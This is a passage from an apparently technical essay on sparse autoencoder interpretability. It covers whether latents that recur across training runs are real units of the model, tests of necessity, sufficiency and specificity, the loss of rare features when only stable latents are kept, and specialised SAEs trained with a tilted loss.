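A latent may describe the activations accurately and still not be a unit that the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside the model and something outside it that the model exploits to carry out a task. An ordinary SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, and its loss does not depend on how later layers use them. The discussion under the LessWrong post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the same problem, that activations can contain structure that plays no part in how the model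 works.

Interventions help identify the model's units, but they can also mislead. The ablations by Gerasimov and colleagues show that stable latents as a group carry information that GPT-2 uses, but they don't show that each latent's direction is a unit. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together with equal strength, and later layers use only one of them. Every run may learn a single latent halfway between the two. Removing that latent deletes both features and changes the output by the same amount as removing the useful one alone. The latent therefore recurs across runs and passes the ablation test, even though half of its squared length lies along a feature that later layers don't use.

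Barez and colleagues recommend three checks before treating an SAE feature as a meaningful unit. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour (sufficiency), and the feature should not contain other concepts (specificity). The halfway latent would pass the first two checks and fail the third. In a real model that failure would be hard to detect, because the two features never occur apart and the researcher does not know their directions.

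### The cost of keeping only stable latents

A researcher might still decide to trust only latents that recur consistently across runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, this rule would discard almost half of the dictionary, and most of the discarded latents did recur in some runs.

The losses would fall more heavily on rare features, including those for minority groups and less common languages, which Song and colleagues are concerned about. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) lists detecting deception, finding outliers in healthcare and recognising underrepresented groups as uses that depend on rare features. Song and colleagues also worry that a high consistency score could make people trust a flawed explanation more than they should.

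Suppose an SAE run has a 30% chance of finding a latent for some rare but dangerous behaviour. A researcher with five runs who keeps only the latents that appear in all of them will keep this one 0.2% of the time. If she keeps every latent that appears in at least one run, she will keep it 83% of the time, but she will also have many more candidates to check.

The right rule depends on the claim. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. One latent that passes tests on the model is enough to show that the model represents something worrying, even if the latent appears in only one run. But a list of stable latents is a particularly bad basis for guaranteeing that the model represents nothing else of the kind, because it omits features the researcher has already seen in some runs.

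Researchers can also make rare features easier to learn. *Decoding Dark Matter* proposes specialised SAEs, which train on text from one subject area, so that concepts which are rare in general text come up often. They can also use a tilted loss, which replaces the average of the errors ℓ with

(1/t) ln(average of e^(tℓ))

When t is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average. When t is large, the worst-reconstructed inputs, which often contain rare concepts, dominate. In the paper's experiments, specialised SAEs captured more rare concepts than standard SAEs, and a large t led to more balanced learning of common and rare concepts. Training several specialised SAEs with different seeds would show whether latents for rare concepts also recur more often once the SAE has enough examples of them.
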